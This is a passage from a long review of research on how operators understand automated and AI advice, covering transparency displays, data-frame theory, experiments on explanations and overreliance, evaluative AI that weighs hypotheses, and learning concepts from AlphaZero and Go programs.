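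An air traffic controller watching two converging aircraft would learn at Level 1 that the software predicts a conflict. At Level 2, the controller would also learn that the software projected the current climb in a straight line without taking the clearance into account. Level 3 would give the time and distance of the closest approach, with a margin of error. Of the four senses of understanding, Level 1 covers the content of the conclusion and Level 2 covers its grounds. Level 3 covers the likely error only as far as the software can estimate it, and software that has no record of clearances can't include them in its margin of error.

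Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate kinds of information, so an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to increase trust, because a good display should make people trust an unreliable machine less. They measure success by whether operators accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. The scheme counts it as a separate error when an operator rejects wrong advice but then chooses another wrong option.

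Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the scheme with college students who directed unmanned vehicles through 24 missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. The students did eight missions with basic information about the plans, eight with the agent's reasoning added, and eight with projected outcomes and their uncertainty as well. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. The students performed better with each added level of information, and their workload and response times did not increase.

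People can become more accurate in such an experiment without understanding anything better. Suppose that one of two plans is always right, that the machine recommends it 80% of the time, and that explanations make people accept the recommendation 10 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong. The correct recommendations then add 8 points to their overall accuracy and the wrong ones subtract 2, a net gain of 6 points. Mercado and colleagues' agent was right only five times in eight, so the same shift would have gained 2.5 points, which made the experiment a fairly demanding test. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programs that used the scheme, reports that the students also became better both at accepting the agent's correct plans and at rejecting its wrong ones.

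Seeing the agent's reasons probably helped because the students had facts that the agent had left out. Someone who knows the commander's intent can see that it is missing from the agent's reasons. The conditions were favorable, since the experimenters had already given the students the relevant fact and told them what kind of decision they faced. Each display also included everything in the one before it, so the experiment cannot show whether projections would have helped without the reasons. In a replication by Stowers and colleagues, described in the same review, participants again did best with the fullest display but took longer to respond.

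Another of the programs measured awareness directly, by having people watch a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad and answer questions modeled on SAGAT. Projections helped them predict what the robot would do and understand its reasons, even though the display of its main reason had not changed. The effects were modest (η², the share of variation explained, was about 0.06), and showing the robot's uncertainty added no further benefit. Participants only monitored the robot, so the study does not show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

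### "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour"

An experiment with a simulated convoy shows that a little more explanation can easily do harm. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied whether seeing a software agent's reasons would make people less complacent about its advice. The agent recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a reason such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw both the reason and the age of the report behind it, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

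Participants who saw the reason chose routes better and were less complacent. Those who also saw the age of the report did about as badly as those who saw no reason, and reported more trust in the agent. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both the original and the proposed route, reasons gave little help to anyone and seemed to harm people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

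An information-processing theorist could say that the extra item used up attention in an already demanding task. But "1 hour" is very short, and its meaning is unclear. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted, or the age may only show that the agent's information is old. Data-frame theory suggests that participants needed to know something about how long fog lasts to interpret the number. Giving people a rule for interpreting the age could distinguish between the two explanations, because it would add to what they have to remember but should help if the unclear meaning was the problem.

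### Results across the transparency experiments

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, most of them on military tasks. The nine that measured situation awareness were split between improvement and no effect. Workload increased in only two experiments, which counts against the fear that explanations overload people. Twelve of the 17 used participants with no expertise in the task, and sample sizes ran from 10 to 176.

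Some of the few results from professionals come from nuclear operators. In one experiment, licensed operators rated their own awareness higher when the automation announced why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. In another, operators supervised an automated agent that was starting up a whole plant, with extra displays of what the agent was doing. The displays did not improve their awareness, and with them operators detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked less of its information. Perhaps they were watching the agent instead of the plant. If so, the displays drew attention away from the evidence operators needed to check the agent, as an information-processing account would predict.

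Meta-analyses disagree about whether transparency improves performance on average. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that it does. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) report in *Transparent systems, opaque results* that a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed. Sargent and colleagues also found that transparency improved people's situation awareness and made them depend more on automation. The added dependence may explain part of the gain in accuracy.

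*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) studies this question with a task the research group has used repeatedly, in which people choose the better of two unmanned vehicles for a mission. An aid recommends a vehicle and is right 80% of the time. The high-transparency display shows how the aid scored each vehicle on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. If the aid has failed to account for rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol appears on the map but not in the aid's graph, so an operator can find the error by comparing the two. Some errors are too small to change the recommendation, so the operator also has to judge whether the error matters.

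In the first of the two experiments, 73 students did 150 such missions. The detailed display made them faster but no more accurate. When students could choose how much detail to see, they asked for more on 41% of missions across the two experiments, mostly those they found difficult, but this did not improve their accuracy either. An analysis that pooled the group's studies did find improvements in accuracy, speed and workload, so the average benefit in this task is probably real but small enough that a single experiment can miss it. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in several earlier studies, transparency made people agree with the advice more even when it was wrong. Those people could see the reasons for the advice but apparently did not use them to check it.

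Explaining an aid's reasons seems to help operators more than giving them a number for its confidence. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that reasons helped people use an aid accurately, while information about the aid's confidence did not. Participants in the dot experiments similarly ignored figures on the strength of the aid's evidence. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that transparency made people more accurate, but feedback meant to correct their trust did not.

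Pharmer and colleagues obtained a similar result for confidence ratings in a simulated ship-navigation task. They also studied the effect of teaching people the aid's method beforehand. In an earlier experiment, students followed an aid 71% of the time although it was right about 87% of the time. They followed 89% of its advice to turn right but only 63% of its advice to turn left, because they had learned that ships should normally turn right and pass behind. For the new experiment, the researchers included this rule in the aid's calculations and told the 72 participants so. Participants then followed the aid more and kept a safer distance.

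In the students' old frame, a left turn broke the rules, which may have made correct advice look wrong. A sentence of instruction may have changed that frame. But the aid had also changed, since it now gave weight to the rule and may have recommended fewer surprising turns. Comparing the two experiments therefore cannot separate the effects of a better explanation from those of more agreeable advice.

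### Explanation as the operator's own work

Klein's group would expect such mixed results, because they doubt that any tool can give its users a frame. Sieck and colleagues therefore recommend software that helps analysts think through the facts they already have, rather than software that tries to think for them.

Klein later applied this view to AI with the psychologists Robert Hoffman and Shane Mueller. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for a US military research program on explainable AI, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) point out that participants in experiments on explanations usually have to explain the system to themselves. Participants build their own explanation from the reasons they are shown. Mueller and colleagues call this process "explanation-as-exploration" and recommend tasks that support it, such as comparing contrasting cases, finding the odd case out,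 or looking for the system's errors.

For the camera software at Kenwood High School, reviewers might look at photographs of phones, umbrellas and snack bags and predict which would set off an alert. They could then compare a bag that set off an alert with a similar one that did not, and change the lighting or the position of the hand to see when the alert appears. Their predictions would also measure their understanding. Mueller and colleagues suggest asking people to predict an AI's output and then interviewing them. This is a better test of whether they have a useful mental model than asking whether they liked an explanation.

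This approach takes more time than a Patriot crew with one minute has, so it belongs mostly in training. The Marine lieutenants learned only the traps they had practiced, which suggests that reviewers would need to explore each of the software's main kinds of error. The approach also takes effort. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), people who had to be more aware of the situation behind an AI's recommendations worked harder, but they found the task less frustrating and thought they did better.

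### When an explanation comes too early

Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, draw on Weick's work on organizations instead of Klein's on experts. They argue that better explanations alone will always fall short, because people's understanding also depends on who they are, whom they work with and what they have just been doing. They turn Weick's seven properties of sensemaking into seven claims about AI explanations.

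| Property of sensemaking | Claim about AI explanations |
|---|---|
| Identity | People adopt the explanations that fit a good opinion of themselves |
| Social context | The same explanation works differently in different groups and workplaces |
| Looking back | Giving an explanation before people have thought about the output harms their sensemaking |
| Acting on the environment | The order in which people see explanations changes what they understand |
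| Ongoing activity | An interruption, and the emotion it causes, changes what people take from an explanation |
| Extracted cues | Highlighting different parts of an explanation leads to different understandings |
| Plausibility over accuracy | People with a plausible explanation do not go on to look for the accurate one |

Kaur and colleagues illustrate the claim about timing with a radiologist who uses software that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays and highlights the parts of the image that influenced its answer. In a real study they draw on, some models relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body, because these happened to differ between images of infected and uninfected patients. A radiologist who sees the highlighted image right away may notice the bright areas in the lungs, find them plausible and stop there. One who first reads the X-ray and thinks about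 what the software should be using will have formed an expectation, which a highlighted marker would contradict.

In the terms of data-frame theory, the radiologist who stops early has borrowed the machine's frame. Kaur and colleagues did not test this or any of the seven claims, and they say their examples illustrate the claims but do not prove cause. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, published in 2021. People relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide before seeing it, wait for it or ask for it than when they simply received it with an explanation. They also liked those three designs less. Because the experiment delayed the recommendation along with its explanation, it does not show that an early explanation is harmful in itself.

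Kaur and colleagues also use a case in which no explanation of a prediction would have been enough. Clinics in Thailand tried a model that developers had trained on mostly American eye photographs to detect diabetic eye disease. Some clinics had no dedicated room for photography, which made the images uneven. The model also gave results immediately, while patients were used to waiting weeks and might not have planned for a trip to a specialist in another city. A nurse could know which part of the image had led to a referral and still not know what to advise a patient who could not travel.

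### Explanations for wrong answers

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were favorable and answer law-school admission test questions with help from an AI assistant about as accurate as they were. People did better with the assistant's answers than alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Kaur and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to change the approach to explanation.

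Later experiments found conditions in which explanations help. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced their reliance on wrong answers when checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. This result fits an information-processing account well. A path drawn through a maze is easy to check because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Most operators' problems have no such test, and the explanation may take as long to check as the conclusion.

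Language models make the problem worse in one respect, because they can write a fluent justification for almost any answer. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether they were correct or incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. In data-frame terms, a fluent explanation gives the reader a complete story, and an inconsistency gives them a reason to question it. Sources help by giving people information that the answer did not contain.

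A general warning helps less. Also in 2025, Jessica Bo and colleagues had 400 people answer logic questions and estimate quantities from pictures, first alone and then with advice from a language model. Several measures meant to prevent overreliance, including a disclaimer, made people accept wrong advice less often but generally did not help them tell good advice from bad. Answering alone first was not enough to give them that ability either.

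People seem to need to know where a particular system fails. In 2023, Ángel Cabrera and colleagues gave some of their 225 participants short descriptions of the kinds of cases on which an AI did well or badly, in tasks such as spotting fake reviews and identifying birds. The descriptions could improve people's accuracy, both by helping them catch the AI's mistakes and by leading them to rely on it more where it was better than they were. Participants gained one kind of understanding, knowing when a conclusion is likely to be wrong, without learning how the AI worked.

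The result limits what Sieck and colleagues can claim. Perhaps no one can give an operator a whole frame, but a sentence like "the detector often mistakes shiny packaging for a gun" is a fragmentary mental model that a designer can write down. Its usefulness still depends on the operator's own knowledge, since it doesn't help someone who cannot tell that the object in the picture is a snack bag. Someone also has to find the weakness first and notice when a software update removes it.

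## Systems that offer hypotheses instead of a verdict

An operator who disagrees with a recommendation has to reconcile it with their own conclusion, but an explanation gives reasons only for the recommendation. For example, a school reviewer who thinks the object in a photograph is a phone can learn why the software classified it as a gun, but gets no help in testing whether it is a phone.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) proposed evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against several hypotheses instead of making one recommendation. Miller compares a system that makes recommendations to a friend called Bluster, who tells you what to do and then justifies it. He compares evaluative AI to a friend called Prudence, who asks what you have in mind, lists the evidence on both sides, and does the same for any other option you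 raise. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster, though this did not test which approach leads to better decisions.

Miller's main argument is that a recommendation gives people an extra problem. A doctor already has to work out what is causing the patient's symptoms. Once software offers a diagnosis, the doctor also has to work out why the software produced it and whether to believe it. Explanations of the recommendation mostly help with this extra problem. Zheng, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making*, add that when the doctor's diagnosis differs from the software's, the two become competitors, and the doctor has to settle the conflict alone or give in.

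Miller based the proposal on data-frame theory, treating a frame as a kind of hypothesis. In a sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, software starts with seven possible conditions and highlights the three most likely. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's color, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. The doctor can then check the other two in the same way.

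The evidence Miller cites fits Prudence better than it fits this screen. In Rudolph's study of anesthesia residents, those who fixated on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possible diagnosis did not do much better. The residents who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Prudence helps a person test an idea they have already proposed, while the screen highlights three options before the doctor has proposed any.

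### Data-frame theory as a procedure

Zheng and colleagues turned the theory into a procedure that a person and a program can carry out together. Let I be the raw information, such as a magnified photograph of a lesion, and let t count the steps. Eₜ is the set of evidence available at step t, and Hₜ is the set of hypotheses under consideration. Three functions connect them:

- Extraction, fₜ, turns raw information into evidence, so Eₜ = fₜ(I).
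- Retrieval, rₜ, selects the hypotheses that the evidence suggests, so Hₜ = rₜ(Eₜ).
- Scoring, s(Eₜ, h), gives a number from 0 to 1 for how well a single hypothesis h explains the evidence.

The procedure stops when the best-scoring hypothesis, h*, reaches an acceptance threshold, δ. Until then, the next step adds evidence, hypotheses or both:

Eₜ₊₁ = Eₜ ∪ fₜ₊₁(I)

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ∪ rₜ₊₁(Eₜ₊₁)

The symbol ∪ means that the new set contains everything in either of the two. Retrieval can also use the old evidence.

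Zheng and colleagues built a prototype for diagnosing skin cancer. Its model first estimates seven features dermatologists look for, such as streaks or a network of pigment, and then bases its diagnosis on them. A doctor who corrects a feature therefore also changes the diagnosis.

Suppose that δ is 0.8. (This case is invented, except that melanoma also joins the list after a correction in the demonstration by Zheng and colleagues.) The software finds a regular pigment network and no streaks, and these findings are E₁. It retrieves two harmless conditions, an ordinary mole and a seborrheic keratosis, and scores them 0.6 and 0.2. Neither reaches 0.8. The dermatologist notices dark streaks at the edge of the lesion and marks them, and the software suggests what the marked area might show. The dermatologist confirms irregular streaks, which become part of E₂. The software now also retrieves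 melanoma and scores it 0.85, while the mole drops to 0.3. Melanoma has reached δ, so it is h* and the procedure stops.

The doctor can intervene in all three functions. They can correct the evidence, add a diagnosis the software left out, exclude one that seems irrelevant, or move a piece of evidence from the supporting to the opposing side. The screen also distinguishes evidence the doctor has confirmed from evidence that only the software has proposed.

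The formulas leave out half of the theory. In data-frame theory, the frame affects what people count as data, but here extraction depends only on the raw information. Nothing in fₜ would make a doctor who already thinks the lesion is a mole overlook the streaks. The function can change from step to step, but the formulas don't specify what changes it. The sets also only grow, whereas people who reframe discard and reinterpret old facts, and the prototype lets its users do this.

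The stopping rule could end the search too early. If the mole had scored 0.85 at the start, the procedure would have ended before anyone marked the streaks. Joe, the student pilot over Ohio, had a frame that fit his instrument readings well for half an hour. Zheng and colleagues had not yet tested whether dermatologists would keep looking after a high score. They describe the prototype as a proof of concept and plan a study with dermatologists.

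### Evidence for every answer

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran a controlled test of the approach, using a measure called the weight of evidence:

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Here x is one piece of evidence, and the fraction is the factor by which it multiplies the odds of h. The weight is positive if the evidence supports the hypothesis and negative if it counts against it. The pump alert discussed earlier multiplied the odds of a fault by 18, so its weight is the natural logarithm of 18, or about 2.9. The inspection that found nothing unusual divided the odds by 4, so its weight is about −1.4. The two weights add up to about 1.5, which favors a fault.

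Yet the chance of a fault was only about 4%. Weights of evidence leave out the base rate, so an operator who sees only the weights could be badly misled. Le and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing their data so that every answer was equally common. A clinic can't do that, because ordinary moles far outnumber melanomas.

Their 302 participants, all laypeople recruited online, judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw that evidence without being told which price it supported. The third saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, but no prediction. The model was wrong for half of the houses.

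| | Prediction with evidence | Evidence without the prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Gave a different answer when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score penalizes people for being confident in wrong answers and unsure of right ones. The group with evidence for all three prices did best on it, by a small but statistically significant margin, and took no longer than the other groups.

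How useful this would be elsewhere depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with a prediction, the full evidence reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 21 percentage points and increased disagreement with right ones by about 7. If those rates held for any model, and everyone who departed from a wrong prediction found the right price, the full evidence would reduce errors only when the model was wrong at least about a quarter of the time. The break-even point is uncertain because people would probably follow a more reliable model more readily. However, a model that is wrong half the time favors any design that makes people follow it less.

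Le and colleagues also asked 95 other people to explain their choices. Those shown evidence for all three prices used the model's evidence more than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had about equal support. But for one house the evidence pointed strongly to the wrong price, and everyone who saw it chose that price. The evidence for every hypothesis came from the same model, so it could all be wrong together.

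### Tests with less favorable results

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. Some people had no help, some got a recommendation in one of three forms, and some explored evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how well they told real themes from false ones, but people who explored evidence without a recommendation spent 48.5 seconds on each decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those with a bare recommendation.

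The criterion for accepting a theme was 0.19 lower than the control group's with a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower with an explained one. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, because a forensic analyst with a lower criterion would accuse more innocent people. But the baseline criterion was 1.16, on a scale where 0 favors neither answer, so people started out very reluctant to accept a theme and recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that is harmful depends on which is worse, wrongly accepting a theme or missing one.

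Participants who were given evidence but no recommendation had a criterion 0.09 below the control group's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Benk and Miller conclude that this design preserves people's own standards. The support for that conclusion is modest, because the estimate for the evidence-only group lies about halfway between the control group and the group given a bare recommendation.

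Clinicians under time pressure seemed to do better with a recommendation than without one. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 medical providers decided whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no support in some cases and a display that summarized the findings and flagged abnormal ones in others. In the rest, the same display ended with a risk estimate and a recommendation, which was wrong a quarter of the time. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the recommendation as with no support. They were 1.26 times as high with the summary alone, but that difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.98). Neither display slowed the clinicians down.

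The recommendation may not explain all of the difference in accuracy. Clinicians often settled on an answer before it appeared. Those early answers were right 64% of the time in cases that would end with a recommendation and 55% of the time in cases with only a summary, although the displays were identical up to then. A few clinicians later corrected wrong early answers, which accounts for some of the gap but probably not all of it. The summary also did not sort the findings into evidence for and against each treatment, so it was not evaluative AI in Miller's full sense. The results are therefore better evidence about withholding a verdict than about offering hypotheses.

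### Frames that people make themselves

A system can also let people build the frame and then work with that frame, instead of handing them a verdict. Alotaibi and Baber (2022), in *Mixed-Initiative Sensemaking with Automation*, studied this with 22 cards, each with a fact about a fictional terrorist threat. Participants sorted the cards under their own labels, and then under labels that simulated what a computer might provide: who, what, where, when and how. In a second session they sorted some of the cards again, with colors showing how reliable the information was, and worked out which attack was coming.

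Participants at first took about 20 minutes to sort with their own labels, compared with 5 minutes with the provided ones. But they sorted more consistently with their own labels, with an average correlation between sessions of about 0.9, compared with 0.56 for the provided ones. Alotaibi and Baber conclude that computers should adapt to people's frames instead of supplying them. The result also fits the finding that people remember what they produced better than what they only read, and participants had spent four times as long on their own labels.

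Participants used no cards marked red, the least reliable grade, and used yellow ones only when they needed them. Alotaibi and Baber take this as evidence that people believe a computer's confidence ratings, but the ratings are meant to help people avoid unreliable information. To find out whether people trust such ratings too much, an experimenter would have to make some of them wrong, which Alotaibi and Baber left to later research. The study was a pilot with four participants, so its results are only suggestive.

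Huang, Fatir and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative Scaffolding*, built a system that starts from a data analyst's story. The analyst types a claim such as "Asia is cheaper but more crowded," and the system finds relevant charts. Each sentence stays linked to its charts, and the analyst can branch the story to follow a rival explanation. A timeline records how each new insight changed the account, using categories adapted from the data-frame model.

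Twenty experienced users of data tools each completed one task with this system and another with a conventional one that had the same data and could answer questions in plain language. With the story-based system, they considered more alternatives on average (8.75 versus 3.25) and recorded more insights (15.65 versus 6.85). They spent less than two minutes longer on a task of about half an hour, and rated the work as less mentally demanding. Their confidence in presenting their conclusions to others did not rise significantly.

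With the new system, people edited their story within 30 seconds after 35% of their moments of reflection, compared with 59% with the conventional one. But they reflected more than twice as often with the new system, so they probably made more of these edits overall.

The experiment shows that software can get people to consider more alternatives without making the work feel harder. It doesn't show that they understood the data better, because the tasks were to recommend neighborhoods and travel destinations, which have no correct answer to score against. The system also drafts insights for users to accept, which may have raised the insight count.

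A hospital project in Norway suggests why it matters that people have a view of their own. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025) spent 18 months following a team that developed an AI system to predict cerebral palsy from videos of infants. Technical explanations of the model did not satisfy the clinicians, but they came to trust it when a simple graph let them check its prediction against their own assessment. They always had an assessment because the hospital allowed the team to show them predictions only after they had decided on treatment. The study covered three clinicians and nine infants, so it can show what made these clinicians willing to trust the system, but not whether their trust was well placed.

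### The frame as part of a control loop

Schrills and Franke include the operator's frame in their Integrated Information Processing model, in which person and machine share one control loop. For example, a technician who runs an industrial oven reads its temperature, compares the reading with a target, and adjusts the fuel to close the gap. In the model, the reading is the input, the target is the reference, and the adjustment is the output. The person and the machine contribute to each of them.

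The machine's contribution to the input is data, and the person's is information about the context. For the reference, the machine has its algorithm, and the person has a "cognitive frame" of priorities, expectations and ideas about which cues matter. The output combines what the machine can do with what the person can do. Schrills and Franke define a quality that each part should have:

- Input adequacy exists when person and machine together have enough sufficiently correct information for the task. Software that plans emergency care may know a patient's medical history, while only the staff know that the patient will need an interpreter.
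- Reference consonance exists when the aims and methods of the person and the machine do not contradict each other. It would be low if a program for moderating an online community favored harsh replies while its manager wanted to encourage newcomers.
- Output operativity exists when each enables the other to act in a way that helps with the task. A thermostat that reports a high electricity price is less useful than one that also suggests which room to cool and by how much.

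People who sense that one of these is too low try to correct it, for example by supplying a missing document or changing a setting. Schrills and Franke present evaluative AI as a way to raise output operativity, because evidence for and against each option helps people choose.

Reference consonance would not have protected the Patriot crew, because the software's broad criteria and the crew's generic training agreed and shared the same fault. Under the model, the incident could still count as a failure of input adequacy, since the crew lacked a working identification signal. But people judge whether they have enough information partly by their frame. The *Vincennes* crew, convinced of an attack, may have felt no lack of information. Klein's group would say that the frame affects the input as well as the reference.

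Schrills and Franke call the model a design heuristic. They leave it to later research to establish whether the three qualities are separate, how to measure them, and whether they predict anything that established measures such as trust do not.

### Time, effort and the missing hypothesis

Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, when people have time to explore their options. Miller concedes that the approach will probably not reduce mental effort, and that people who ignore recommendations might ignore evidence too.

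A system can start helping operators understand their options before an emergency. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 32 professional pilots who had to choose an alternative airport after something went wrong in flight. One version of the system gave hints throughout normal flight about problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, so that pilots could already know their options when an emergency began. This helped them think beyond what the system could take into account, although Zhang and colleagues note that such support can be disrupted. Decisions were faster when the system combined the hints with recommendations during the emergency, so in that setting a verdict was useful to pilots who had already been following the evidence.

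A shortlist can also narrow the operator's thinking. A doctor who sees three highlighted conditions may never consider a fourth. The experiments on house prices and word themes could not detect this because their choices always included the correct answer, which an operator's shortlist may not. Every house had a low, medium or high price, and every theme was either present or absent.

The prototype by Zheng and colleagues chooses its shortlist by conformal prediction, which makes the list long enough to include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. That rate holds on average for cases like those used to set up the method, so the method offers little protection against a condition the model has never seen. Users can add a diagnosis from a list of others, but they have to think to do it.

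*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that ranks hypotheses. It would represent evidence and hypotheses as weighted arguments that support or attack one another, then calculate how strong each hypothesis is. In a simplified medical example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, ahead of a drug that opens the airways at 0.31. A doctor who disagrees could change the weight of a symptom or add an argument, and the ranking would update. This makes the machine's reasoning easier to challenge, but the paper reports no test with users. Yin and colleagues describe the ranking as the system's preference and leave the decision to the person. Miller had warned in 2023 that showing a probability for each option might make people fixate on the most likely one. A ranking could have the same effect, since a doctor in a hurry might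 read only the top option and treat it as a recommendation.

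## Conclusions beyond the operator's own knowledge

A doctor can weigh the evidence for melanoma against that for an ordinary mole because the doctor knows both conditions. But sometimes a machine reaches a conclusion that the operator could not have reached and has no frame for. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played its second game of the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. It placed move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever played so early. Commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

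An information-processing theorist would want to show viewers AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances and the continuations it had considered, give them time to study both, and teach them how the program works. AlphaGo tried to maximize its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so when it was ahead it often gave up points for safety. A viewer who knows this can make sense of some moves that otherwise look weak. But it does not explain move 37, which came while the game was still open. To understand that move, a viewer has to see what the stone does for the groups around it, which takes years of experience with Go.

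Data-frame theory predicts that people will understand the move only once they have a frame in which it is a good one, and that they can build this frame only from what they already know about Go. A display of winning chances would show a beginner that the move was good but not why. Endsley could accept this, because in her account schemata also come from experience in a field. The accounts differ mainly in the first remedy they suggest, which is a better view of the machine in Endsley's and more knowledge of the subject in data-frame theory.

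### Grandmasters taught by a chess program

People can sometimes learn the missing concept from the machine. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts they had extracted from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

AlphaZero turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a pattern in these numbers that separates the line of play the program chose from a line it considered and rejected. In symbols, they looked for a list of weights v such that

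v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

where z is the program's list of numbers for the positions in a line, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. Among the lists of weights that meet this condition, they took the one whose weights have the smallest total size, so that only a few of the numbers matter. Each such list represents a concept, but it comes without a name or a description.

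The researchers then kept only the concepts that were new and teachable. A concept counted as new if it was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. It counted as teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero, after training on positions that illustrated the concept, chose the stronger version's moves more often in other positions.

Four grandmasters each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three phases. They first tried positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four scored higher in the last phase than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points. If each phase had the same number of puzzles, the smallest gain was one extra puzzle out of 16, and the largest was five out of 12.

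Luck alone would raise all four scores at most about one time in 16, so the gains are probably real. But Schut and colleagues describe no control group and therefore cannot rule out that the last puzzles were easier or that the players had warmed up. The players did not learn one of the concepts. The study also counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer, so a player who had learned to guess its moves would score as well as one who understood the idea. Having the grandmasters play out the positions against equally strong opponents who had not seen the solutions would help distinguish understanding from guessing.

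The result fits data-frame theory, because the grandmasters received examples instead of explanations and had to work out what the examples had in common. They could draw on more chess knowledge than almost anyone alive, and the study is no evidence that an ordinary club player would learn the same concepts from the same puzzles. Even the grandmasters may have learned them only for positions like those they practiced, as the Marine lieutenants did with their ambushes.

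Professional Go players have had a much longer course of this kind. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. After programs overtook the best humans, the quality of the moves rose and players made more moves that nobody had made before. Some of the improvement may come from memorized openings. Players had years to study the programs' games, and they could test an idea by playing it and seeing who won, which few operators can do.

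Other work on chess suggests that some machine knowledge may be hard to teach. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the layers of a grandmaster-level chess network encode human concepts such as control of the center. The concepts could be read from the early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the strength of the network's play. The deeper layers may still hold the human concepts in a form that the method could not read. If they do not, an explanation in familiar chess terms would be easy to follow but would leave out much of what produced the move.

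### Whether reliance wears the knowledge away

People who learn from a machine need knowledge to start from, and relying on machines may erode it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a central dilemma in which using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it. They cite a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues that followed experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4% afterward.

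Budzyń and colleagues did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes at the centers could explain part of the drop. The doctors may also have searched less carefully because they had grown used to a machine that pointed things out. They are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like, and a loss of attention would be little evidence that they had lost any of the knowledge from which people build frames.

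In an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let some of them practice mathematics with GPT-4, a language model. Students with an ordinary chat version did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help, instead of answers, largely avoided this harm. The students using the chat version apparently got the answers without learning the mathematics. The danger may therefore be greatest for newcomers, who would once have learned a job by doing the part that the machine now does. No comparable experiment seems to have followed trainee controllers or analysts long enough to show whether they end up with fewer or poorer frames.

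### Relying on a conclusion without understanding it

Perhaps operators do not need to understand such conclusions. Reliabilist philosophers hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer does not know how the process works. People accept a calculator's square roots on this basis.

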